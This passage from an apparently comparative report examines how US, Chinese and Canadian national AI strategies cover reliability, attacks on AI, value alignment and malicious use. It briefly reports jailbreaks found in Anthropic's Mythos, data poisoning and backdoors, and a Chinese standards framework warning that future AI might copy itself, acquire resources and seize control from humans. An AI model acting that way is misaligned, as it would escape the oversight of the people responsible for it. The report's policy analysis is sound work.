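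Resistance to attack appears in more provisions than any other topic. The Department of Homeland Security is to set up a centre where operators of power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure can share information about threats to AI, and to issue guidance on AI-specific weaknesses. Defence and intelligence agencies are to develop standards for AI assurance and for high-security data centres. To prevent theft, several agencies are to help American developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders. NIST is to make sure that teams who respond to cyber incidents can also handle failures of AI systems. The Action Plan names data poisoning (tampering with training data) and adversarial examples, so it plainly covers attacks on AI and not just general computer security.

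To address malicious use, the Action Plan calls for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate their most advanced models' ability to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. According to the plan, foreign adversaries will probably soon have models that pose the same risks as American ones. CAISI is also to examine adversaries' models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. On deepfakes, the plan focuses on fake evidence in court and suggests a voluntary standard for detecting it.

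The 2025 Action Plan is strictest on biosecurity. It would require every institution that receives federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also calls for a means of enforcing this, because the existing system lets suppliers attest to their own compliance. OSTP is to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers. The plan's other tasks on AI risk mostly involve research, guidance and voluntary cooperation.

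All four of these areas have named agencies, but the three pillars list no funding amounts for them. By this report's measure, the work is assigned, and any funding has to come from agency budgets.

### Alignment with what?

The Action Plan uses the word "alignment" in its three pillars, but not for the AI safety topic. The word refers to the coordination of workforce spending, to agreement among allies on export controls, and to whether Chinese models repeat the party's line. The plan calls for CAISI to study those models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". A keyword count like the one Zeng and colleagues used could therefore wrongly record the plan as covering alignment three times.

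The political sense is somewhat related to the technical one. A Chinese model that avoids a forbidden subject may be aligned with its developer but not with a user who wants a straight answer. The Action Plan also recommends that the US government contract only with developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". But it treats the problem as developers choosing the wrong values. Its three pillars do not discuss systems that end up with goals nobody chose or systems that escape human control, both of which the Council had considered in 2016.

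The 2025 Action Plan also calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its voluntary framework for helping organisations manage AI risks. Slattery and colleagues list large-scale disinformation as a malicious use of AI. An organisation that relied on the revised framework could prepare for hackers and still overlook AI-generated propaganda. The stated reason for the change is that government policy should not interfere with free speech. This is a serious concern, but it applies less well to a foreign state running thousands of fake accounts.

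### Praise, complaints and the first year

The plan drew more support from people worried about AI risk than its opening pages would suggest. Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, reports that some AI safety advocates gave many of the recommendations qualified support. Major technology companies welcomed the plan's deregulation.

The American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published five days after the government's plan, criticises it for overlooking several high-stakes subjects and lists interpretability and model behaviour first. This seems inconsistent with the plan, which has a whole provision on interpretability. The criticism makes more sense if it is about how much the government should do, since a research programme with no budget is a small response to the plan's admission that nobody fully understands these systems.

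A later audit shows what agencies did with the recommendations. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 of them and checks the public evidence up to 27 August 2026:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public output | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

The record is strongest on recommendations that an agency can satisfy by issuing a document. This favours safety work, because much of it consists of guidelines and test reports. CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It has also published a preliminary study, conducted with the UK's AI Security Institute, of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center regards this as an operating evaluation programme, but found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy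 AI systems or protect infrastructure.

The biosecurity provision is the strictest on paper, but there is less evidence of progress on it. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding still follow a 2024 screening framework, under which suppliers attest to their own compliance. The Wilson Center found no government-wide replacement with enforcement powers and no system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, though it says some of the work may not be public.

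At the start of June 2026, ten months after the Action Plan, DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge, a programme for research on interpretability, control and robustness, in collaboration with CAISI. According to DARPA (2026), the programme follows directly from the Action Plan and should concentrate on basic research that national security needs and companies are not already doing. It is also supposed to make it easier for leading AI companies to invest in the three subjects. A nonprofit organisation will run the AI Forge forum, which DARPA plans to launch in summer 2026. Griffin (2026), writing for a company that helps applicants find grants, reports individual awards of $750,000 to $3 million and counts 15 research challenges in the accompanying report. If those figures are right, the research now has funding, though a handful of such awards would be tiny compared with what the companies spend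 on building models.

### The missing research plan

The Action Plan promised a new national AI research plan, led by OSTP, with interpretability, control and robustness among its priorities. The new plan does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The delay matters for value alignment because the earlier research plans were the only national documents to address it. The new plan could restore the 2016 paragraph on value alignment or drop the subject.

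In the meantime, OSTP has published the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), dated August, which was required by a 2022 law on semiconductors and science. It covers technologies from hypersonic missiles to biotechnology, so it is not an AI strategy by the definition used here. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that the strategy lists 12 subfields under AI and autonomy, including "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security". Being on a list of critical technologies is not much of a commitment, but OSTP and the National Security Council are due to coordinate a more detailed strategy for each technology, including AI.

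The administration's ideas for legislation are further from the four topics. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that, according to the law firm DWT (2025), was intended to encourage AI development by overriding or penalising burdensome state regulation. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. The Wilson Center's summary of them includes protecting children, preventing censorship, dealing with the local effects of data centres, training workers and creating a national standard that overrides some state AI laws. It does not mention reliable systems, attacks on AI or value alignment. Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators* adds that the White House does not want Congress to create a new body to regulate AI. Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*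 finds much of the language too vague to tell Congress what steps to take.

### A voluntary framework that companies can hardly refuse

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The administration responded with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about cybersecurity. Agencies must strengthen their own defences and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software weaknesses. The attorney general must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order provides no new money for research on finding weaknesses with AI, and only directs the budget office to check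 whether existing grant programmes have funds available.

The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies must develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit.

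The scheme covers models based only on their hacking ability. It would exclude a model that was mediocre at hacking, even if the model gave expert advice on biological weapons or pursued the wrong goals. The Action Plan's test is broader because CAISI is to look at weapons as well as cyberattacks.

In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) credited the order with providing the basis for workable regulation but thought it failed because it was not mandatory. Within two weeks many observers had the opposite complaint. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and its public version, Fable. The Wilson Center explains that Anthropic's partners had found ways to jailbreak the models. The controls restricted access by non-Americans, but they caused the whole public to lose access until 1 July.

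OpenAI was the next company affected. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. On 8 July the administration gave the company "the green light" for a general release, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's analysis, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best product for nearly three weeks will not treat the next request as optional. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already reached a similar conclusion in June, when its *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the voluntary programme as an involuntary system of licensing or preapproval.

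A writer in Just Security pointed out that the order did not invoke any statute allowing compulsory licensing, and predicted that courts would immediately block an attempt without one. Instead of issuing permits, the government used its existing power over exports in one case and made a request in the other. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that the president can exercise such a power in secret, without rules that a company could cite or a judge could review.

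The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal website Lawfare, found that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

A government's actions can differ widely from its published strategy. In 2026 the American government intervened against malicious use more forcefully than in any earlier year, but a researcher who coded the published order would find a voluntary scheme and a promise not to require licences.

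### Steerability

Three days after the cybersecurity order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the use of AI by the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. The new memorandum is mainly about getting advanced models into use faster, but it also requires that they be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word.

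Reliability there means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the system's intended use. Together they cover what this report calls reliability. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues chosen objectives. This is the closest recent American policy comes to addressing value alignment, and it goes further than requiring good behaviour because it concerns what happens inside the system. But the definition doesn't address whether the objectives are the right ones. The cost-cutting benefits system, for example, was perfectly steerable in this sense. The memorandum also requires AI systems to operate within the law and the Constitution, which rules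 out some bad objectives but still allows most foolish ones.

The memorandum requires agencies to prioritise research on all four properties, as far as Congress provides the money. Defence and intelligence officials had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI systems and to develop a joint strategy for managing the risks. The memorandum covers only national security, so none of these duties applies to a benefits office.

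Commentators disagree about the direction of these policies. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees both June documents as a turn towards caution after a period in which companies faced fairly few restrictions. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The privacy group EPIC reads it the same way in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The text of the memorandum fits Small Wars Journal's account better, since most of its deadlines are for buying, sharing and staffing. The cybersecurity order and what the government did to Anthropic ten days later give more support to Klare's view.

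### Coverage in 2023 and since 2025

The table below combines the 2023 research plan and executive order in one column, and the Action Plan and the two June documents in the other. Value alignment counts as "named" in 2023 because the research plan reaffirmed the strategy under which the Council had placed that topic in 2016. None of these documents commits a specific sum to any of the four topics, so no entry is higher than "assigned". Any AI Forge awards would come later, from agency money.

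| Topic | 2023 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Assigned: testing guidelines from NIST | Assigned: evaluations by NIST and CAISI, research by security agencies |
| Resistance to attack | Assigned: red-teaming guidelines from NIST | Assigned: DARPA research, threat sharing, security standards |
| Value alignment | Named | Not named; related research on control and steerability assigned, mainly for national security |
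| Malicious use | Assigned: reports on safety tests, DNA screening | Assigned: tests for cyber and weapons risks, DNA screening, prosecutions; misinformation to be cut from NIST's framework |

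## China: the 2017 development plan and the safety documents that followed

The State Council, the executive branch of China's central government, writes the country's main AI plans, which are mostly about industry. A standards committee writes the most detailed documents on AI safety, which include the longest lists of risks. The plans alone contain much less about the four topics than Chinese officials have published overall.

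The earliest of the plans, the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), came out on 20 July 2017, nine months after the first American research plan. It covers chips, schools, courts, farming and the armed forces as well as research, and its targets come in three stages:

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
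| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some areas | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws and ethical norms; "AI security assessment and control capabilities" |
| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and ethical norms |

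The State Council did not define the assessment and control capabilities promised for 2025 or say which body should have them, so it is much harder to tell whether China had them by then than whether an industry had reached 400 billion yuan. The targets for 2030 do not mention assessment.

### What "controllable" meant in 2017

The opening part of the plan commits China to the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", and Chinese officials have repeated these adjectives ever since. In this phrase, "controllable" describes the development of AI, so the State Council may have meant that the government could steer the industry, not that a person could stop a machine. In the *15th Five Year Plan*, which runs from 2026 to 2030, "independent, controllable" hardware and software seems to mean products that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. The word alone is therefore poor evidence that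 anyone was thinking about loss of control.

Most of the safety content in the 2017 plan is in its fifth part, after the chapters on technology, industry and money. The State Council calls for a supervision system that holds designers accountable and monitors how people apply AI. Evaluators would assess a system's complexity, risk, uncertainty, interpretability and other properties. The government would develop systematic tests and build a platform for testing and certifying AI products. This was quite thorough for 2017, and such tests might have caught the benefits system that refused people with rare illnesses. But the same passage begins with national security and the protection of secrets, and its stated priorities are jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term.

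The plan also treats reliability as a research problem. The State Council wanted theories of machine learning with "strong generalization capabilities", which a system needs to handle cases unlike any in its training data.

To guard against attacks, the plan calls for research on AI cybersecurity, better protection of AI products, and tools for evaluating the security of algorithms. It does not mention poisoned training data or objects altered to fool a system, both of which the American plan described in October 2016.

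The 2017 plan barely covers malicious use. The State Council promised tougher penalties for abusing data, invading privacy and acting against moral standards, but it was more interested in how the government could use AI. It expected the technology to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so help maintain social stability. Slattery and colleagues list surveillance among the malicious uses of AI, so someone using their list to classify the plan could record part of it as an example of the risk.

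The 2017 plan mentions long-term risk only once, in a sentence on international cooperation where the State Council promised to study common problems "such as robot alienation and safety supervision". The plan does not explain "robot alienation". The phrase may refer to machines that turn against their makers, which would be close to loss of control, or to something vaguer about robots and society. The American plan of 2016 had named four lines of research on long-term risk.

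The plan set up an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to carry it out and left the division of tasks to later documents. None of its safety passages specifies a responsible body or an amount of funding. This report therefore counts reliability and resistance to attack as topics the State Council named but did not assign.

### A single word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. A translator's note in CSET's English translation of a Chinese policy, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. Translators of Chinese AI policies have to choose one of the two words or print both.

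The choice between "safety" and "security" can change what a coder records. In the full English translation of the five-year plan, a sentence about a framework for controlling AI risks includes the phrase "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026), a newsletter article, translates the same Chinese phrase with "safety monitoring" instead. A coder who read the full translation would probably record resistance to attack, while one who relied on the newsletter would probably record reliability.

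A single translation can also render the same Chinese word in different ways. The English text of the 2017 plan has "safe, reliable, and controllable" in one place and "secure and controllable" in others. Zeng and colleagues counted safety and security as separate topics with separate keywords, so their method could count one Chinese word in the plan as two topics. News reports have the same problem. DataGuidance's *China* (2024) uses "safety governance framework" in its headline and "Security Governance Framework" in its first sentence for the same document.

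Faveri and Bhasin's code "Ensure Safety and Security" combines the two ideas, so the distinction between them would not affect it, which is one advantage of a vague code. A coder who wants to separate them has to ask what kind of harm a passage is meant to prevent. In CSET's translation of the State Council's August 2025 AI policy, one task is headed "Boost security capability levels", but the risks listed under it are opaque models, hallucinations (false model output presented as fact) and algorithmic bias. None of these requires an attacker, so the passage is mainly about reliability.

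*Anquan* also appears where the government wants to use AI to protect the public. The 2017 plan has a section on AI for policing, food inspection and earthquake warnings, and the 2025 policy has a similar one. These passages don't cover whether the AI itself is safe, so a coder should leave them out.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The 2025 policy is the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called AI Plus. These "opinions" are instructions to every ministry and province, and they meet both conditions for a national strategy. Their purpose is to get people to use AI. The State Council wants the adoption rate of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 90 per cent by 2030.

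Safety is the last of 14 numbered tasks. The policy covers reliability most clearly, in its references to hallucinations and opaque models. The State Council also wants "security capabilities" for models, data and infrastructure, which could include defences against attack. It calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, but does not describe an emergency. The policy does not mention AI-assisted fraud, hacking or weapons. It addresses loss of control only through the usual adjectives, and it has no separate safeguards for agents, although it promotes the use of agents almost everywhere. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner, coordinates the initiative, but the safety task has no lead agency.

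The five-year plan has more authority. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved it in March 2026. The plan guides budgets and regulation across the government. But it covers subjects as varied as grain reserves and glaciers, so it is not an AI strategy by the definition used here.

According to aisafetychina, the plan mentions AI 30 times and has a surprising amount on AI safety for a document of its kind. The previous five-year plan had only a brief reference to safety technology. The new one includes commitments to manage AI risks throughout a system's life and to strengthen security assessments and algorithm registration. Its only examples of the risks these measures should catch are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", which touch on malicious use but not the other three topics. According to the newsletter, general mechanisms are sensible in a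 document that has to last five years. That is fair, although the plan does include technical detail on how to train models more efficiently.

The plan also calls for exploring paths towards general AI but has no passage on keeping such a system under control. The industry minister went further at a press conference during the same legislative session, saying that AI must "remain under the control of people".

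China does not seem close to passing a general AI law. The legislature's standing committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI, in almost the same words as the year before. According to the newsletter, lawmakers will probably keep adding AI provisions to existing laws, as they did with the Cybersecurity Law in 2025.

### A plan addressed to other governments

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a diplomatic document whose 13 points are proposals to all countries, so it does not count as a national strategy either. Premier Li Qiang announced it on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its own plan. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes it as building on an initiative that President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023.

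In the plan's most useful passage on reliability, the ministry calls on governments to prefer reliable AI in public services such as health care, education and transport, and to assess the safety of these systems regularly. The tenth point, on AI safety, proposes risk testing, secure development standards and sharing information about threats, which would help against attacks. To prevent malicious use, the plan suggests ways to trace AI services. It does not discuss systems that escape human control, although it lists "safety and controllability" among its principles.

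On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The five-year plan had called for this body. The next day, a conference in the same city released another action plan, on AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan calls for countries to act "in light of their national conditions", which leaves each government to decide how much to do.

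### The standards committee's list of risks, 2024

TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in September 2024. The framework has far more technical content than any of the plans. It is guidance without legal force, and AGORA's entry, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, classifies it as applying mainly to private companies.

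The committee divided risks into those inherent in AI systems and those that come from the way people use them. Three of the four topics appear clearly:

- **Reliability:** models hallucinate, and they may perform worse or make wrong decisions when their surroundings change.
- **Resistance to attack:** attackers can steal or alter a model, plant a backdoor, poison its training data or craft inputs that mislead it.
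- **Malicious use:** AI can help people find software weaknesses, write phishing emails and commit crimes. It can also lower the expertise needed to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

The framework also covers loss of control. TC260 warned that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. This warning is more explicit than anything in the State Council's plans. The committee listed the risk under ethical risks, right after AI's effect on traditional views of employment, fertility and education.

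Its countermeasures are more specific for weapons than for attacks on models. TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data and to improve their ability to trace a system's end users. An inspector could check both steps. The advice on attacks is mostly to adopt secure development standards and protect systems from tampering, so a developer who already knew about poisoned data would learn little about how to stop it.

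The list also shows how much *anquan* can cover. The risks TC260 described as inherent in AI systems include the danger that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software, which most foreign researchers would call a trade policy issue.

### Open models and circuit breakers, 2025

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre released version 2.0 in September 2025. Both bodies come under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that leading laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei had contributed to it. The new version is also voluntary.

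It was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A flaw in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain one for their own purposes. Sheehan and Singer thought the proposed remedy weak because the document only calls for better assessment of how flaws spread. Any serious restriction on open models would conflict with AI Plus, the State Council policy published three weeks earlier, which promotes them enthusiastically.

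Sheehan and Singer also highlight version 2.0's discussion of weapons. Version 1.0 already warned that AI could help non-experts make weapons, and it gave the same advice, word for word, to exclude weapons data from training. Version 2.0 adds that the danger could arise through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it prepares an answer. This weakens the case for excluding the data, because a model trained without it could still find and explain a document that contains it.

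The framework describes this problem as "loss of control" over knowledge of weapons. This report classes it as malicious use, because the concern is terrorists using an AI system that does what they ask, so a keyword search for "loss of control" would put it under the wrong topic.

Loss of control in the usual sense appears at the top of a new appendix on trustworthy AI. The framework recommends that developers build in human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision, and it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. A stop button is useful when people notice that a system is failing. It would not have helped with the cost-cutting benefits system, because the ministry saw falling expenditure and had no reason to press it.

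Chinese commentators took these additions seriously. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. He called this a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy. Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries as evidence of what influential scholars think, but as an imperfect guide to what regulators will do.

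### Wrong goals and official values

Neither the 2017 plan nor AI Plus discusses how an AI system comes to have the wrong goals, a problem that a government can overlook even if it worries about losing control of AI. The closest phrase in the 2017 plan is "ethical and moral multi-level judgment structure", which could mean either software or a committee that weighs moral questions. AI Plus calls for a theory of "AI for good", which expresses a hope about how the technology will benefit people. A reader classifying the documents generously might count either phrase as a reference to value alignment, but the State Council set no research task on that topic.

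Chinese policy does cover values extensively in another sense, because the government requires AI output to respect official ones. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services offered to the public require providers to uphold "core socialist values". TC260's 2024 framework lists "ideological security" among the things that AI-generated content could threaten. American officials also have this sense of alignment in mind when they check Chinese models for party talking points.

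The requirement partly overlaps with technical alignment, because developers can use similar training methods to make a model refuse a political question or a request for help with a bomb. A company that does one well has some of the skills for the other. But value alignment concerns the goals a system pursues on every subject, whereas a content rule applies only to what it produces on certain subjects. The benefits system could issue thousands of unjust refusals that contain no politically sensitive words, and an inspector checking its letters for forbidden content would pass them all.

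The two can also conflict, for example if a content rule makes a ministry chatbot avoid answering a claimant's question about protests against benefit cuts. A coder who records "values" without recording whose values they are cannot distinguish a safety measure from censorship.

### Voluntary on accidents, binding on content

The difference between the plans and the frameworks supports a favourable reading of the record, in which China handles safety through standards and regulation and uses its headline plans for economic goals. On that reading, the thin safety content of AI Plus is weak evidence of how much attention officials give to safety.

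Since 2024, TC260 has been developing technical standards to put the AI safety framework into practice. Four months after the first version, it published a draft list of the standards needed, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks by how capable a system is, what it is for and how widely people use it. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to NIST's voluntary one, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster.

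China's binding AI regulations suggest a more sceptical reading. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the main driver of these rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns, and they do not expect this to change. The five-year plan's chapter on national security puts political security "at the top of the agenda" and includes the security of ideology. Its section on cybersecurity covers internet content and campaigns against online rumours as well as infrastructure protection. Counting every use of *anquan* as evidence of technical safety policy would therefore greatly exaggerate how much of it there is.

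The labelling standards fit both readings, because a label on a synthetic video helps people recognise a fraud and also helps a regulator find and remove material the party dislikes. Officials finished these standards early, but that does not show which purpose mattered more.

Censorship cannot explain everything in the frameworks, however. Warnings about poisoned training data or self-copying AI do little to help censors, and TC260 hardly needed a long technical list to justify content rules that already existed. The sceptical reading is stronger on companies' current obligations, because rules on politically sensitive content are binding while the advice on circuit breakers and weapons data is voluntary. Until TC260's guidance becomes mandatory, it is better evidence of Chinese experts' concerns than of developers' practices.

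Political and technical concerns may overlap most on loss of control. Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control. A government that values control so highly has its own reasons to take the risk seriously, even if it never funds research on value alignment. Sheehan and Singer also judge that, for now, China gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

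### Coverage in 2017 and in 2025–2026

The second column of the table combines AI Plus, the five-year plan, the global action plan and TC260's frameworks. It includes both frameworks because version 2.0 builds on the 2024 text. TC260 asks each industry's regulators to adapt its grading system but cannot require them to, so the table treats its work as voluntary guidance rather than an assigned task. Neither the 2017 plan nor AI Plus sets aside money for any of the four topics.

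| Topic | 2017 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Named: testing, certification, research on generalisation | Named: hallucinations and opaque models in AI Plus, assessment of public services in the global plan; voluntary guidance |
| Resistance to attack | Named: AI cybersecurity, tools to evaluate algorithms | Named: security of models and data in AI Plus; voluntary guidance on theft, poisoning and misleading inputs |
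| Value alignment | Not named; "robot alienation" listed for international study | Not named in AI Plus; voluntary guidance on loss of human control; separate binding rules on official values |
| Malicious use | Barely named: penalties for abuse of data and privacy | Named: deepfakes in the five-year plan, misuse in the global plan; voluntary guidance on cyberattacks, weapons and open models |

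## Canada: from the 2017 research programme to the 2026 strategy

Canada's 2017 strategy was a programme to keep AI researchers in the country, and it barely covered safety. The 2026 strategy, *AI for All*, has a chapter on protecting Canadians and promises C$50 million to a government institute that studies AI risks. Neither the American Action Plan nor China's AI Plus commits a sum to any of the four topics. But *AI for All* covers the topics very unevenly, and it mentions keeping AI aligned with people's interests only once, in a chapter on helping Canadian companies grow.

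### Paying people to stay

In March 2013 Google bought a year-old startup from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students. Other American companies began hiring professors and students out of Canada. University administrators and business executives then lobbied the government for AI funding, according to The Logic's *Canada bet big on a national AI strategy. Is it paying off?*

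In its March 2017 budget, the federal government gave C$125 million to CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, to run a strategy with three new institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto. According to the budget text reproduced in the OECD's database of AI policies, Canadian talent and ideas were in demand abroad, but the activity had to stay in Canada for the country to benefit. The Government of Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a press release on the opening of the Vector Institute, presents AI as an opportunity for industries from agriculture to financial services.

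CIFAR's page on the Government of Canada strategy listed four goals: to increase the number of outstanding researchers and skilled graduates, to link the country's centres of excellence, to lead international thinking on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI, and to support a national research community. The strategy therefore covered ethics and social effects from the start, but as subjects for academic study. None of the four goals mentions unreliable systems, attacks, misaligned goals or misuse.

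The American research plan had included a paragraph on alignment five months earlier, so the idea was already available to governments. That plan listed problems for agencies to fund. CIFAR had less reason to list any, because it chose researchers and let them pick their own problems.

### Standards, a failed bill and a safety institute

The second phase began with money from the 2021 budget, and the Government of Canada divides it into commercialisation, standards, and talent and research. Standards are the closest of these to safety because a good one lets a buyer check a seller's claims. For example, a ministry could require a supplier to show how its benefits software performs on rare illnesses. But the Standards Council's C$8.6 million was a small part of the package. The three institutes received C$60 million, and the AI Governance Tracker, an unofficial database, lists C$40 million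 for computing.

In June 2022 the government also introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, including harm to people and biased results. It would also have made it a crime to release a system that its maker knew was likely to cause serious harm, or to use one to defraud the public. These provisions would have addressed reliability and malicious use. But the first draft left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, and the act would not have applied to federal institutions, such as a benefits office.

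The bill died in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before a final vote. But the government had already published a voluntary code for developers of advanced generative AI in September 2023. In it, the government asked developers to protect their systems against cyberattacks and to have testers try to break those systems, so the code covered resistance to attack more directly than any Canadian strategy has.

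The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI, an abbreviation it shares with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation) came out of the 2024 budget. The government announced its main AI measures nine days before the budget. Rutka (2024), in *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*, lists C$2 billion for computing, C$350 million for adoption and C$50 million for safety, so computing got 40 times as much as safety. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024* adds that the C$50 million covers five years from 2024–25.

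The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with two research streams. CIFAR runs a programme that draws on university researchers, and the National Research Council, the government's research body, works on government priorities. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the Council promised projects on the "safe and reliable development of AI systems". Yoshua Bengio, the founder of Mila and lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*, wanted something more ambitious, and Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* quotes him calling for "robust safety guarantees" for the most advanced models.

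About a week later, the institute joined its foreign counterparts in San Francisco for the first meeting of an international network, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers. Canada's national strategy still had no safety content, because the government kept the institute and the strategy separate until *AI for All* brought them together.

### Three pages on protection

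Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the new strategy at a Toronto hospital on 4 June 2026. The government had collected more than 11,000 submissions from the public and appointed a task force of 28 experts. An economic update in April had already named the strategy's six pillars, but the update contained no specific details or proposed funding, according to Global News (2026).

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is mainly about adoption. Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and the government wants 60 per cent to have adopted it by 2034. It believes distrust is discouraging people from using AI, citing a survey that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in the technology. The first pillar is therefore about protecting Canadians and democracy. The government writes that "trust is not a brake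 on innovation", because people who feel safe will use AI sooner.

This is a sensible argument, but it makes safety valuable mainly for the confidence it creates, and people can trust a system that is unsafe. The cost-cutting benefits system could win a great deal of trust with polite letters and quick decisions while refusing valid claims. A hidden flaw in a popular product does not reduce trust until somebody finds it.

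The first pillar takes up three of the document's 50 pages. Half of its actions concern privacy and harm online. The government promises a stronger privacy law for consumers, online safety laws that would also cover chatbots, legal tools against deepfakes, and protection of elections from AI-enabled misinformation and foreign interference. It will also keep reviewing the law on how federal bodies handle personal information. A related bill from December 2025, the Protecting Victims Act, was already before Parliament. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, it would ban distributing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent and threatening to distribute intimate images.

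The other half is closer to the four topics:

- The safety institute gets C$50 million to track new risks, do technical research and publish evaluations of AI models.
- The Standards Council gets renewed funding, so that testing and certification can follow common standards.
- A "Canada Trusted AI Certification" will help people recognise trustworthy products.
- The government will work on AI transparency, including watermarks for AI-generated content.
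- Officials will work with frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) and with other countries to protect critical systems from cyber and national security threats.
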